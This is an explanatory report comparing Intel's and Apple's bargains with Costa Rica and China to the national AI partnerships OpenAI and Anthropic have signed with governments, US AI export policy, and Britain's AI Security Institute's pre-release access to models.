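In 1995 Intel sold more than 85 per cent of the world's microprocessors, and it soon needed another plant to assemble and test them. Costa Rica was an unlikely choice. It was best known for coffee and bananas, and its clothing factories faced competition from neighbouring countries that had recently become politically stable and paid much lower wages. *Moving Up the Global Value Chain* (Monge-González, 2017), a study for the International Labour Organization, reports that Costa Rica was already trying to attract industries that needed better-educated workers.

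The Costa Rican Coalition for Development Initiatives (CINDE), an agency founded in 1982 to bring in foreign investment, negotiated with Intel. *Attracting high technology investment* (Spar, 1998), a World Bank paper, is the best-known account of the negotiations. CINDE got Costa Rica onto Intel's list of possible sites, then arranged for the company's staff to meet the ministers and other officials who could answer their questions. Costa Rica's rivals included Mexico, Brazil and Chile, all much larger economies, and Intel's choice of Costa Rica shocked them, according to The Tico Times (2012).

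Intel asked about tax, electricity, flights and technicians. Costa Rica could answer the tax questions mostly by pointing to its existing free-zone law, which let exporters import materials duty-free and pay no tax on profits for eight years, then half the normal rate for four more. Intel thought electricity was too expensive, so the state utility introduced a cheaper rate for all large industrial users. The government agreed to let foreign airlines run more flights to San José, and the country's technical institute worked with Intel on short courses for technicians.

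Other companies could therefore use most of what Intel obtained. TEPAV (2010), a Turkish research institute that used the case to train officials, drew the lesson that concessions "need not be firm-specific". A general concession costs more because every qualifying company can claim it. But it also helps attract the next investor, and would be harder for a government to withdraw quietly than a private promise to one company.

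When Intel (1996) announced the plant on 13 November, it said construction would have to wait for permits, an electricity supply and access to development programmes. It set the same condition for a chip factory in Texas that it announced that day. Work in Costa Rica began the following April. Intel (1997) expected the plant to cost about $300 million and employ up to 2,000 people. A World Bank Group case study, quoted in the World Bank's *Costa Rica wins big with Intel*, concluded that Intel's requirements had pushed the country to improve its infrastructure immediately, and that recruiting Intel had helped shape the country's strategy for attracting other companies.

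### What the plant added to the economy

By 2006 Intel employed 3,000 people in Costa Rica and its suppliers another 2,500, according to a study reported by The Tico Times (2006). Intel's staff earned an average of $836 a month, almost double the national average of $438, and the company had spent $7 million on training the previous year. The work also became more demanding. An Intel manager told LatinFinance's *Costa Rica Supplement* (2013) that the plant now produced 80 per cent of the company's server microprocessors.

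Intel's presence probably encouraged other companies to come. *Intel*, a Harvard working paper by Larrain, Lopez-Calva and Rodriguez-Clare (2000), treated this "signaling" effect as one of the main benefits, alongside exports and training. High-technology goods and more sophisticated services grew from 1.2 per cent of Costa Rica's exports in 1980 to 41.4 per cent in 2012. Intel was only partly responsible, since the country had been opening its economy and courting exporters for a decade before the plant was built.

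Export figures exaggerate what an assembly plant adds to an economy. If a plant imports parts worth 80 and exports finished chips worth 100, exports rise by 100, but the country has produced only 20 of that, and part of the 20 is profit that belongs to the foreign parent. In 2012 Intel was Costa Rica's largest exporter, and The Tico Times put its contribution at 6 per cent of GDP. When Intel announced two years later that the factory would close, an adviser to the incoming government expected GDP to fall by only 0.3 to 0.4 per cent over the next year, according to tutor2u, a British teaching website. The gap suggests that much of the chips' value was produced outside Costa Rica, although the two figures measure different things and Intel was keeping its engineers there.

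Local suppliers gained less than the government had hoped. The foreword to Monge-González's study contrasts Costa Rica's consistent efforts to attract foreign companies with its patchy support for domestic ones. CINDE was good at recruiting investors, but teaching Costa Rican companies to supply them needed its own money and staff.

### Two closures

On 8 April 2014 Intel said it would move all its Costa Rican assembly and testing to Asia. It cut 1,500 jobs but kept its engineering and design departments, which had about 1,000 staff, and promised to add 200 posts there, according to The Tico Times' *Intel to close Costa Rica chip assembly plant, lay off 1,500 workers* (2014). QCostaRica reported that Intel's workforce in the country fell from 2,800 in April to 1,550 by the end of the year, including 250 people at a new testing laboratory called the Megalab. Intel gave the old plant's machinery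 to other companies.

Monge-González argues that the change benefited Costa Rica because the remaining work was better paid and more of its value came from within the country. Intel supplied much of the data for the study, and its staff commented on drafts, so the assessment is not independent. The argument is plausible for the engineers but less so for the assembly workers, few of whom could have moved straight into chip design.

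Intel later brought assembly and testing back to Costa Rica. *Intel to close Costa Rica assembly plant* (Naranjo, 2025) reports that the company invested about $1.5 billion in the country between 2020 and 2023. Costa Rica's earnings from processing goods for foreign owners rose from around $114 million to $750 million a year. In July 2025, Intel announced that it would close the operation again and move the work to Vietnam and Malaysia.

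The reasons had little to do with Costa Rica. In a memo to staff, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wrote that the company had invested "too much, too soon" and that its factories had become "needlessly fragmented". He cancelled planned projects in Germany and Poland at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that Intel was cutting about 15 per cent of its workforce, more than 25,000 jobs. A better offer from CINDE might not have changed the decision, because Intel wanted fewer sites.

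Under the obsolescing bargain, Intel's spending should have strengthened Costa Rica's position, but an assembly plant is much easier to move than a mine. Intel already had larger plants in Asia, and the one in Vietnam accounted for more than half of its worldwide packaging and testing capacity. According to Digitimes, by October 2025 Intel was asking the authorities in Ho Chi Minh City to help with equipment permits and ensure the equipment's safe transport by air.

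Intel had about 3,400 staff in Costa Rica before the second closure, according to bne IntelliNews' *Intel pulls back from Costa Rica in fresh blow to manufacturing hub* (2025), and said that more than 2,000 engineering and corporate jobs would remain. On a web page written before the announcement, Intel credited its Costa Rican business with 60 per cent of the country's research and development exports. If that figure is roughly right, Costa Rica still depends heavily on Intel, though less on its factory than before.

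Some evidence suggests that Costa Rica was less exposed than the two closures imply. The expected loss of GDP in 2014 was modest, and the country has built a successful medical-device industry, which has been one of its top exporters for years. According to Verdict, Costa Rica was also the first of six partner countries to get support from an international fund created by the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chipmaking. However, other multinationals can leave too, and CINDE had no means of making them stay, though it could help replace them. Hours after Intel's announcement in 2014, Bank of America said it would close its Costa Rican operations, cutting 1,400 jobs.

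### How Apple trained its suppliers

Apple had no plan to build up China's electronics industry when it moved production there. In the late 1990s, its contractors made computers in several countries, including South Korea, Mexico and Wales. Foxconn, a Taiwanese contractor, made them in China and later in the Czech Republic and California. Production in China was consistently cheaper and faster, and by 2003 Apple had moved almost all of its manufacturing there. Patrick McGee, a Financial Times journalist who tells this history in the book *Apple in China* (2025), said in ChinaTalk's *Apple in China* that nobody planned the move. Suppliers chose China for its workers, and local officials, whose careers depended on factory growth, competed for the suppliers with tax exemptions and land in bonded zones.

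Apple's product designs then turned these factories into places of training. Apple often wanted things nobody had made before, so its engineers flew to the suppliers and worked out the manufacturing process with them. It also bought machines for the suppliers' production lines. The engineers returned the following year to work on a different product.

The first iPhone shows what suppliers could learn. In January 2007, two weeks after unveiling the phone with a plastic screen, Steve Jobs demanded a glass one, even though sales were due to start in June. The American company Corning made the glass. Lens Technology, a Chinese company whose founder had once polished watch lenses for about a dollar a day, cut and tempered it. TPK, a Taiwanese start-up with a factory in the Chinese city of Xiamen, added the coating that makes a screen respond to a finger. According to *How the iPhone was Made in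 China* (2025), an excerpt from McGee's book published in China Books Review, Apple and its suppliers developed a way to etch the touch sensor on both sides of the glass when others could etch only one. They also found a way to bond the display, sensor and cover into one piece.

Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, saw the value of this early. Tony Fadell, who ran the iPod team, told McGee that Apple's engineers would return to Foxconn to find everyone they had trained gone. Gou had moved them to production lines for other customers, such as Dell, and assigned a new group to Apple. Foxconn's other rewards were small. Its revenue doubled from $53 billion in 2007 to $107 billion in 2011, but its profit rose only from $2.41 billion to $2.53 billion.

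Western analysts at the time thought China gained very little from the iPhone. Two scholars calculated that Chinese workers contributed 3.6 per cent of the phone's $179 wholesale cost, or about $6.50. McGee objects that such studies looked at where the components came from and overlooked the work of turning them into a phone. One engineer told him that Corning's glass was useless to Apple until Lens had shaped it. The objection is a good one, though the low figure could also be roughly right about wages, since a factory can earn little on each phone while still learning how to make them.

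The number of people who learned something from Apple is uncertain. In an article republished by WWSG, a speakers' agency, McGee cites Apple's estimate that it has trained at least 28 million workers since 2008, the vast majority of them in China. The total doesn't show how long the training lasted or how much of it was technical. The products Chinese companies went on to make are better evidence. Apple started selling the iPhone X, with its nearly borderless screen, in November 2017, and by the following April all four leading Chinese phone brands had something similar.

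### The agreement of 2016

After Xi Jinping became president in 2013, Apple's executives began to worry that the government would blacklist their products or force the company into a joint venture. In response, Apple calculated how much it was investing in China. Chinese rules let a foreign carmaker count the cost of training workers as investment for the first 18 to 24 months of a new production line. A car then stays in production for about seven years, but Apple changed its products every year, so its suppliers were always setting up new lines. Apple therefore counted a large share of its suppliers' wages as investment, along with billions of dollars of machinery, and arrived at $55 billion a year. McGee acknowledges that the method is disputable but says the government accepted it.

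Pressure on Apple still grew in 2016, when regulators shut down its online book and film stores in China about six months after they opened, and iPhone sales fell sharply. Chandler and Barrett (2021), in *Tim Cook’s secret deal with Beijing is a controversial case study*, compare the regulators' treatment of Apple to China's later crackdown on its own technology companies. In May 2016, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, travelled to Beijing and signed a memorandum of understanding with the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency.

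The memorandum was secret, and outsiders know about it mainly from internal Apple documents that Wayne Ma described in *Inside Tim Cook’s Secret $275 Billion Deal with Chinese Authorities* (2021) for The Information. The China Project's *What did Apple get out of its secret, $275 billion China deal* lists what Ma reported. Some of it comes directly from the memorandum and some from other documents or Ma's own reporting:

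| Reported term or result | Basis |
|---|---|
| Apple would help Chinese manufacturers develop "the most advanced manufacturing technologies" and support training | Ma quotes the pledge |
| Apple would use more Chinese components, work with universities and invest in Chinese technology companies | Ma summarises the pledges |
| Apple would spend more than $275 billion over five years | Estimate in separate internal documents |
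| Apple kept most of its promises, for instance by opening research centres | Ma's assessment |
| Apple won exemptions from several regulations | Ma's account of later events |

The $275 billion was probably not all new money. Apple had already estimated its investment at $55 billion a year, which comes to $275 billion over five years. If the $275 billion figure came from that calculation, Apple was mostly promising to keep investing at the same rate, though it also pledged to invest "many billions of dollars more" than before.

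The pledges closely fitted Made in China 2025, a programme the government had published in 2015 to reduce the country's reliance on foreign technology in fields such as robotics and electronics. Apple was already teaching Chinese suppliers for its own reasons, and with the memorandum it made that teaching part of its case for being allowed to operate freely.

In return, Apple kept control of its products and its business. It did not have to form a joint venture, give the authorities its operating system's source code or let users delete certain built-in apps. It also kept control of the devices that store the encryption keys for Chinese customers' iCloud data. Nobody has published a clause that trades these exemptions for investment, so the only evidence of a connection is the timing and the accounts of Ma's sources. American sanctions, which had crippled Huawei's phone business, also helped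 Apple succeed in China later.

If the connection is real, China relaxed its supervision of a foreign company in exchange for help with industrial policy. It still had the legal power to demand the source code and chose not to insist.

### What each country could withhold

Costa Rica could offer Intel good conditions, but Intel hardly depended on the country, which bought few chips and could be replaced as an assembly site. China accounted for about 15 per cent of Apple's sales in 2020 and nearly 19 per cent a year later, and had the factories that made Apple's products. An iPhone has roughly 1,000 components, so making a million phones a day means handling about a billion parts. McGee thinks any other country would need 10 to 15 years to match that.

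Apple's bargaining power therefore declined over time, as Vernon would have expected, but not for the reason he gave. Kobrin had found that companies with fast-changing technology usually kept their bargaining power. Apple's products changed every year, but each change relied on the same Chinese suppliers, who gained experience along with Apple. An Apple engineer quoted by WBUR (2025) said the company had "trained a whole country", which was now using that training against it.

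The Chinese government deserves only limited credit for this. Suppliers had moved to China long before Apple signed any agreement, and McGee doubts that officials understood before about 2016 how much Apple was teaching. Kyle Chan, a writer on Chinese industry who took part in the ChinaTalk interview, called the suppliers' history "a mixed bag". Apple developed some of them, which then helped the rest of the industry, but others supplied Chinese phone makers such as Oppo and Vivo before Apple hired them. China would surely have had an electronics industry without Apple, though it might have developed more slowly or been less sophisticated.

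Apple also did extremely well out of the arrangement. At the time of the interview it was worth about $3.25 trillion, while Xiaomi, one of its strongest Chinese rivals, was worth $175 billion. McGee accepts that Apple has had the better of the deal so far, but he worries that it has no alternative if relations with China get worse.

India is the best test of that claim. By mid-2025 it was assembling about 20 per cent of iPhones, but many of the components and machines still came from China. McGee says that the Chinese government has blocked machinery exports and that Chinese engineers cannot get visas to India. Rajadhyaksha (2025), a columnist for the Indian newspaper Mint, replies that Apple's training has spread widely enough for India's assembly lines to manage without the Chinese government's cooperation. Assembly is the easiest part to move, so the answer will depend on whether Indian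 companies also learn to make the components.

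## National partnerships offered by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate with governments mostly about getting ministries, schools and businesses to use their models, whereas Intel and Apple negotiated with host countries mostly about factories. Governments want their countries to get the models early and use them well. OpenAI also helps to arrange data centres, which makes it a little more like Intel and Apple. The published terms of these agreements are often vague, so it matters which promises are binding and who can change them later.

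### How OpenAI for Countries works

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, the data-centre project it was building in the United States with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI (2025) said many governments had asked for Stargates of their own. It offered to help partner countries build data centres, give their citizens a customised version of ChatGPT, and set up national start-up funds using both local money and its own. It also promised to keep improving the security of its models. It hoped to pursue ten projects in the first phase.

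Partner countries would in turn invest in expanding Stargate, and so in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership". Host countries have usually asked foreign companies to bring money in, whereas OpenAI asks its hosts to put money into infrastructure in the United States.

OpenAI presents the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defines partly as preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The programme's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI could reasonably defend selling to the UAE by arguing that the country would buy AI from somebody anyway, and that the programme gives countries an alternative to authoritarian suppliers. But OpenAI did not explain in either the launch announcement or the later one about the UAE what it would do if a partner government used its models for repression.

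The programme's security policy, which OpenAI published ten days after the launch, leaves the company in control of its models. Nobody gets access to its models, intellectual property or information systems "without our direct approval". OpenAI also assesses the risks of each new model before deploying it, because some advanced models may be too dangerous for certain locations. A country could therefore host the hardware without getting the newest model or being able to inspect the model it did get.

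The policy also openly puts the interests of OpenAI and the United States first. Its three guiding principles include extending OpenAI's technological lead and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. OpenAI consults US officials, including those who oversee export controls, about its foreign partnerships.

OpenAI has hired people with government experience. George Osborne, Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016, heads OpenAI for Countries. Chris Lehane, a former Clinton White House aide, is the company's chief global affairs officer and led its delegation when it agreed to explore a data centre in Argentina. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, toured the Asia-Pacific region in 2025 to meet governments and possible investors. *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025) quotes his pitch: "We'll provide the engine, and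 they're going to be providing the steering."

### Four OpenAI agreements compared

OpenAI's agreements with the UAE, Malta, Abu Dhabi and Chile have little in common. Abu Dhabi is the largest of the UAE's seven emirates, so its deals add to the national agreement.

| Agreement | Infrastructure | Use of AI | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, May 2025 | A 1-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts due in 2026 | ChatGPT nationwide, and OpenAI's tools in government, energy, health care, education and transport | The UAE invests in Stargate in the United States |
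| Malta, May 2026 | Not part of the reported deal | ChatGPT Plus for citizens | Free to citizens |
| Abu Dhabi, November 2026 | Computing inside the UAE for the state oil company | Permit checks, energy, investment analysis, and wider use in business and education | No total reported |
| Chile, November 2026 | None promised | Possible use in the science ministry, training for civil servants, help for start-ups | No commitment to invest or buy |

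The UAE agreement is the only one of the four that centres on infrastructure. OpenAI's partners are Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI thanks President Trump for making the agreement possible and ties it to an AI partnership that the American and Emirati governments had announced a week earlier. The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. OpenAI does not state how much of its American infrastructure the UAE will fund, so outsiders cannot work out the price of the Abu Dhabi cluster.

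OpenAI explains its promise to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" in the UAE as giving people the ability to use its technology, which is different from paying for their subscriptions. Under Malta's agreement, citizens do get free subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*.

In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI's models are starting to help officials apply the law. The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* describes the four agreements:

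- The emirate's government is converting selected regulations into a format that AI can read, so that a model can help with routine checks on permits and certificates.
- The oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's models on computers in the UAE, working with Inception42, a G42 business.
- The state investor Mubadala will use AI to find investments and assess their risks.
- Inception42 and OpenAI will spend five years expanding the use of AI in the country's government, businesses and education.

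The only pilot of the permit system running in early November covers food imports at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority. The system links each assessment to the regulation behind it, and an official makes the final decision. The link is a sensible safeguard because it lets the official check whether the model applied the rule correctly. How well it works will depend on whether officials have time to check, since someone with hundreds of applications may start approving whatever the model recommends.

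Chile's memorandum with OpenAI commits the two sides to much less. The country's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed it at a conference in California on 17 November. OpenAI and the ministry will explore using AI for the ministry's paperwork and will train civil servants to use it safely. Start-ups may get technical advice and mentoring. A joint team will set goals and write a first work plan. As Constantin reports, the memorandum is non-binding, and later agreements will specify what each side provides.

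### How much OpenAI has built

OpenAI's announcements are better evidence of what it hopes to build than of what exists. Stargate UAE is the easiest to check because OpenAI gave both a size and a date: the first 200 of a planned 1,000 megawatts were due in 2026. ADNOC's agreement in November relies on computers inside the UAE, but G42 or another company might already have owned them, so the agreement does not show that the first phase opened on time.

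OpenAI's other infrastructure agreements are more tentative. In Argentina it signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy, a developer, to explore building a large data centre. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity*, Sur Energy would develop the site and assemble a consortium that includes a cloud infrastructure company. OpenAI said only that it would welcome the chance to become a customer. In South Korea it signed a memorandum with the science ministry to evaluate opportunities for data centres, according to OpenAI's *Samsung and SK join Stargate*. In the same announcement, Samsung and SK hynix set a more definite target of 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, but those chips are for OpenAI's data centres worldwide.

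If OpenAI sets a date for delivering 200 megawatts, outsiders can tell whether it misses that date. But a plan to explore a data centre can lapse without anyone cancelling it, so a list of OpenAI's delayed and abandoned projects would probably leave some out. Counting each announcement as a data centre would be a worse mistake, because a letter of intent puts almost no money into the host country and so adds little to the host's bargaining power.

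### The American export programme

The US government was also involved in the Chilean memorandum. OpenAI said in its announcement that the Commerce Department's American SI (Super Intelligence) Exports Program supported the partnership, and that OpenAI was an anchor partner of the programme.

The programme started as the American AI Exports Program. President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025, giving the Commerce Department 90 days to set it up, and the department launched it on the deadline, 21 October. It aimed to extend American leadership in AI and make the world less dependent on technology from America's adversaries, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts.

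Companies apply to the American AI Exports Program in groups. An "anchor member" leads each standing consortium, according to the trade law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The consortium must offer a "full-stack" package that includes hardware, data, models, security and applications. If the Commerce Department approves the package, American officials add it to what they call a menu for foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports that the department had received 78 applications by July 2026.

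The department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, the day before Chile signed with OpenAI. Buyers who choose a consortium's package can expect American diplomats to be closely involved. The exporters get faster export licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies form a consortium for a single deal and supply only the parts it requires. The department is also setting up a centre in San Francisco, near many of the companies, to help them export.

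The programme's name changed because of an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the order replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence", and *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that it directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but in the programme's name it means what the government used to call AI. The approved packages include Salesforce's software for running business agents, for example. The executive order behind the programme and the help the programme offers exporters stayed much the same.

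The programme gives OpenAI's offers some diplomatic weight, but the U.S. government's control over chips matters more, because OpenAI can offer a foreign government a data centre but cannot license the export of the chips. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the department agreed with Qatar's government to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

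A rule published that month shows how this can favour American companies. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government thinks buyers are unusually likely to pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new requirement if they report certain information, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A Singaporean company that wants its own AI data centre therefore needs a licence that an American company building in Singapore may not need. The rule's stated purpose is to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from getting computing power through third countries, but it also gives the five countries a reason to choose an American partner.

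### Anthropic's agreements with Singapore and Kenya

Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry on 14 October 2026, the day it opened an office there. Co-founder Ben Mann signed for Anthropic and permanent secretary Chng Kai Fong signed for the ministry. The two parties agreed to hold technical exchanges between Anthropic and Singapore's safety institutions on evaluating models, setting testing standards and responding to incidents. The memorandum also covers research on how people adopt AI and responsible use by government and business, according to *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026).

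These subjects are closer to safety regulation than anything in Chile's agreement with OpenAI. But Michael Sellitto, who runs Anthropic's policy work in the region, said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. He added that organisations there could apply, like any others, to the company's verification programme for cybersecurity users (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*).

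Singapore had already sought access to frontier models in June, when its media and technology regulator signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways of getting them for safety testing. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed governments by finding unknown software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Four months after the memorandum, Singapore had an agreement with Anthropic itself, but the agreement gave it no right to see models early.

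The incident-response clause is similarly loose. K. Shanmugam, one of Singapore's senior ministers, had called on AI companies to share information promptly about cyber incidents involving their systems. Sellitto replied that Anthropic would do so as quickly as it responsibly could. Companies sometimes need time to fix a flaw before they describe it, but under that wording Anthropic decides what is responsible. Singapore would have trouble proving that a disclosure came late.

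Both companies also sell to the government whose testers they may work with. More than 1,500 officers at Singapore's government technology agency use Anthropic's Claude Code to build and maintain digital services. OpenAI had signed a memorandum with the same ministry in May 2026 and committed more than S$300 million to a laboratory and about 200 jobs, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. Anthropic gave no figure for investment or staff, and the 12 local jobs it was advertising were in areas such as sales, marketing and finance.

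Singapore also has a financial interest in Anthropic. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in the company in September 2025 and led a $30 billion funding round the following February. Strict rules that hurt Anthropic could therefore cost the state money, though this does not show that the digital ministry will be lenient. The UAE's planned investment in Stargate raises the same concern about OpenAI.

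Anthropic's agreement with Kenya looked more like traditional diplomacy. Abraham Korir Sing'Oei, Kenya's principal secretary for foreign affairs, signed a joint declaration in New York on 22 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. Elizabeth Kelly, a former director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, signed for Anthropic. The witnesses were Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, and Anthropic's Courtney O'Donnell, who has the title of ambassador.

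Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026) lists the declaration's subjects as skills, research, public-sector uses, applications in health and education, and AI safety and evaluation. Individual ministries may later agree programmes under it. If those programmes use government data, Kenyan law will apply, including its rules on data protection and cybersecurity. The declaration does not change Kenya's authority over public data.

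*Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) notes that Anthropic had named Kenya in a threat report only days before the declaration. A company that monitors its models for misuse can learn about threats in a country that the government there does not know about. A programme under the declaration could require Anthropic to share such information with Kenyan officials, which would probably be more useful to a regulator than another course on using chatbots.

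### What the agreements let governments test

None of the announced terms gives a government the right to examine a model before its release. Stargate UAE puts hardware in the country, while OpenAI keeps control of access to its models. Malta's citizens, and presumably its officials, can try the same paid product as any other customer. Abu Dhabi can check the results of its food-import system against its own regulations. This helps it judge that system, but not whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. Chile can propose testing when it writes its work plan.

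Singapore and Kenya have a better starting point because their agreements mention evaluation. A technical exchange could teach Singapore's testers how Anthropic measures dangerous abilities, and they could use those methods on other companies' models. Kenya has less testing experience to build on, so its gains will depend more on what the later programmes pay for. South Korea's memorandum with Anthropic is somewhat more specific. According to Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security*, it provides for cooperation on red-team evaluations of autonomous agents, in which testers try to make the agents misbehave.

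Anthropic has called for governments to have the power to block deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but its memorandum with Singapore gives the state no such power. A memorandum would be an odd way to create it, since a company cannot grant legal authority over its competitors. Anthropic could, however, have promised early access to its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both sought control over what outside reviewers publish, according to a Reuters report that Constantin cites. A government that has to clear its findings with the developer may be unable to warn anyone about a danger it discovers. Even the European Union, which has legal powers to demand documents and request access, has struggled to get what it wants.

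### The case for signing

The first argument for these agreements is that they give countries access to frontier AI. Few countries can afford to train a frontier model, and those that wait to build their own may go years without useful tools. Osborne argues in OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that people use only a small part of what AI can already do, and that the countries that use it most will pull ahead. He reports that a typical power user uses about seven times as much of ChatGPT's advanced reasoning as a typical user. Among more than 70 countries with high ChatGPT use, some use three times as much advanced reasoning per person as others, and income alone does not explain the difference.

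The figures measure how people use OpenAI's product, so they cannot show that heavier use makes a country richer. Causation could also run the other way, if countries with more programmers and researchers find more uses for the product. Osborne's job is to persuade governments to adopt it, but he may still be right that some are slow to do so. In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht, who is more critical of the companies, thinks many governments underestimate AI and that developers are among the few with both a reason and the means to change those governments' minds.

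Training is a smaller benefit but easier to secure. Chile already has a national AI plan with 177 actions across 14 ministries, so its officials can ask OpenAI to help with work they had already chosen to do. Leicht recommends roughly this approach. A country without much money or energy becomes a more attractive partner if it knows which capabilities it needs, and it is less likely to accept whatever the company is selling.

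Investment is the most visible benefit. OpenAI's laboratory in Singapore should bring skilled jobs and give people experience they can take elsewhere. Costa Rica benefited similarly from Intel, whose engineers stayed when the factory closed. The UAE may also gain a regional business, since OpenAI suggests the Abu Dhabi cluster could serve users up to 2,000 miles away. These gains are much less certain where a company has agreed only to explore a project.

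### Lock-in, legal reach and sovereignty

A government that builds its services around one company's model can find it expensive to switch. Suppose a ministry pays 100 a year for such a system, and a rival offers an equally good one for 80. Switching would cost 90 in retraining staff and rewriting software but save only 60 in fees over three years, so the ministry stays. The supplier could raise its price to almost 110 a year before switching would save the ministry money over that period.

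This reverses Vernon's obsolescing bargain, because the customer, rather than the supplier, has sunk the money. Leicht thinks software alone does not bind a customer much but infrastructure does: "If you buy a datacenter, you're largely stuck with it." The contract may require the country to use the supplier's models, or the chips may run those models better than other companies' models. On that view, Malta could end its subscriptions fairly easily, though people who had got used to them would complain, while the UAE would find it much harder to change course.

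Governments can limit lock-in by insisting on standard formats, short contracts and the right to run other models on the same machines. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, suggested using open-source models for some government services. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence launched Latam-GPT, an open-source model for Latin America, in February 2026. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, said the region was "at the table" and "not on the menu", according to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026). A regional model is unlikely to match OpenAI's best, but it could handle some routine work and give Chile a fallback in negotiations.

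The legal objection is that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order a communications or cloud provider within US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is abroad. Neither Kenya's data protection clause nor the location of a data centre in Abu Dhabi can override the act. If a host country's law forbade the disclosure, OpenAI or Anthropic could face contradictory orders from two governments.

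Under the act, American investigators need a legal order to obtain foreign data, usually a warrant if they want the content of messages, and a provider can challenge the order. But the act's special procedure for conflicts with foreign law covers only countries that have a suitable agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Other countries can reduce the risk by having a local company hold the data, provided the American supplier does not control it, or by encrypting files with keys that the supplier lacks. Encryption protects stored files better than files in use, because a model usually has to process a document unencrypted to answer questions about it.

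Washington can also cut off the service, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI is subject to the same government, and its closer ties to the export programme could help it avoid such an order or expose its foreign customers more to American bargaining. Leicht observes that buyers will find it harder to believe a deal increases their sovereignty if American officials loudly promote it. He suggests that Anthropic, which has less computing hardware of its own to sell, could appeal to countries that want more independence, though he adds that this independence might be illusory. He also advises Washington to let some companies keep their distance, partly because it would still have leverage through its regulation of exporters.

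Some governments may find dependence on the United States worth accepting. In June 2026, Chile joined Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the supply of chips and minerals. *AI Conscious Dependence* (Amigo, 2026) describes the logic of the group's founding declaration as "market access for all, frontier access for allies". Chile's market is small, but it can also bargain with the copper and lithium that the industry needs.

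The campaign group Privacy International argues in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* that people cannot easily see how AI models in public services store and process their data, whether a government builds the models or buys them. This objection would apply even if Chile ran everything itself. Local ownership might protect people from a foreign court order, but they would still need someone with the right to inspect the system and the skill to understand it.

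## Britain's AI Security Institute and the 2026 dispute over access

Britain already had early access to frontier models for its own testers, which Singapore could not get from Anthropic in 2026. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before their release, but only because the companies agree to it. In September 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Such refusals are rare, and this one shows fairly clearly which parts of its testing capacity Britain controls.

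### How Britain built the institute

The British government set up the institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco, near the AI companies, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power and over £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

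These sums are large for a government testing body but tiny for the AI industry. Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, put the leading companies' spending on AI this year at about £500 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. That is more than 7,000 times the institute's budget. Britain can afford to test frontier models but not to train a competing one, so its testers need access to models built by others.

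Many of the institute's leaders used to work for AI companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People with this background can tell when a company's explanation is incomplete. But any public body that hires from the industry it examines may also come to see problems the way the industry does.

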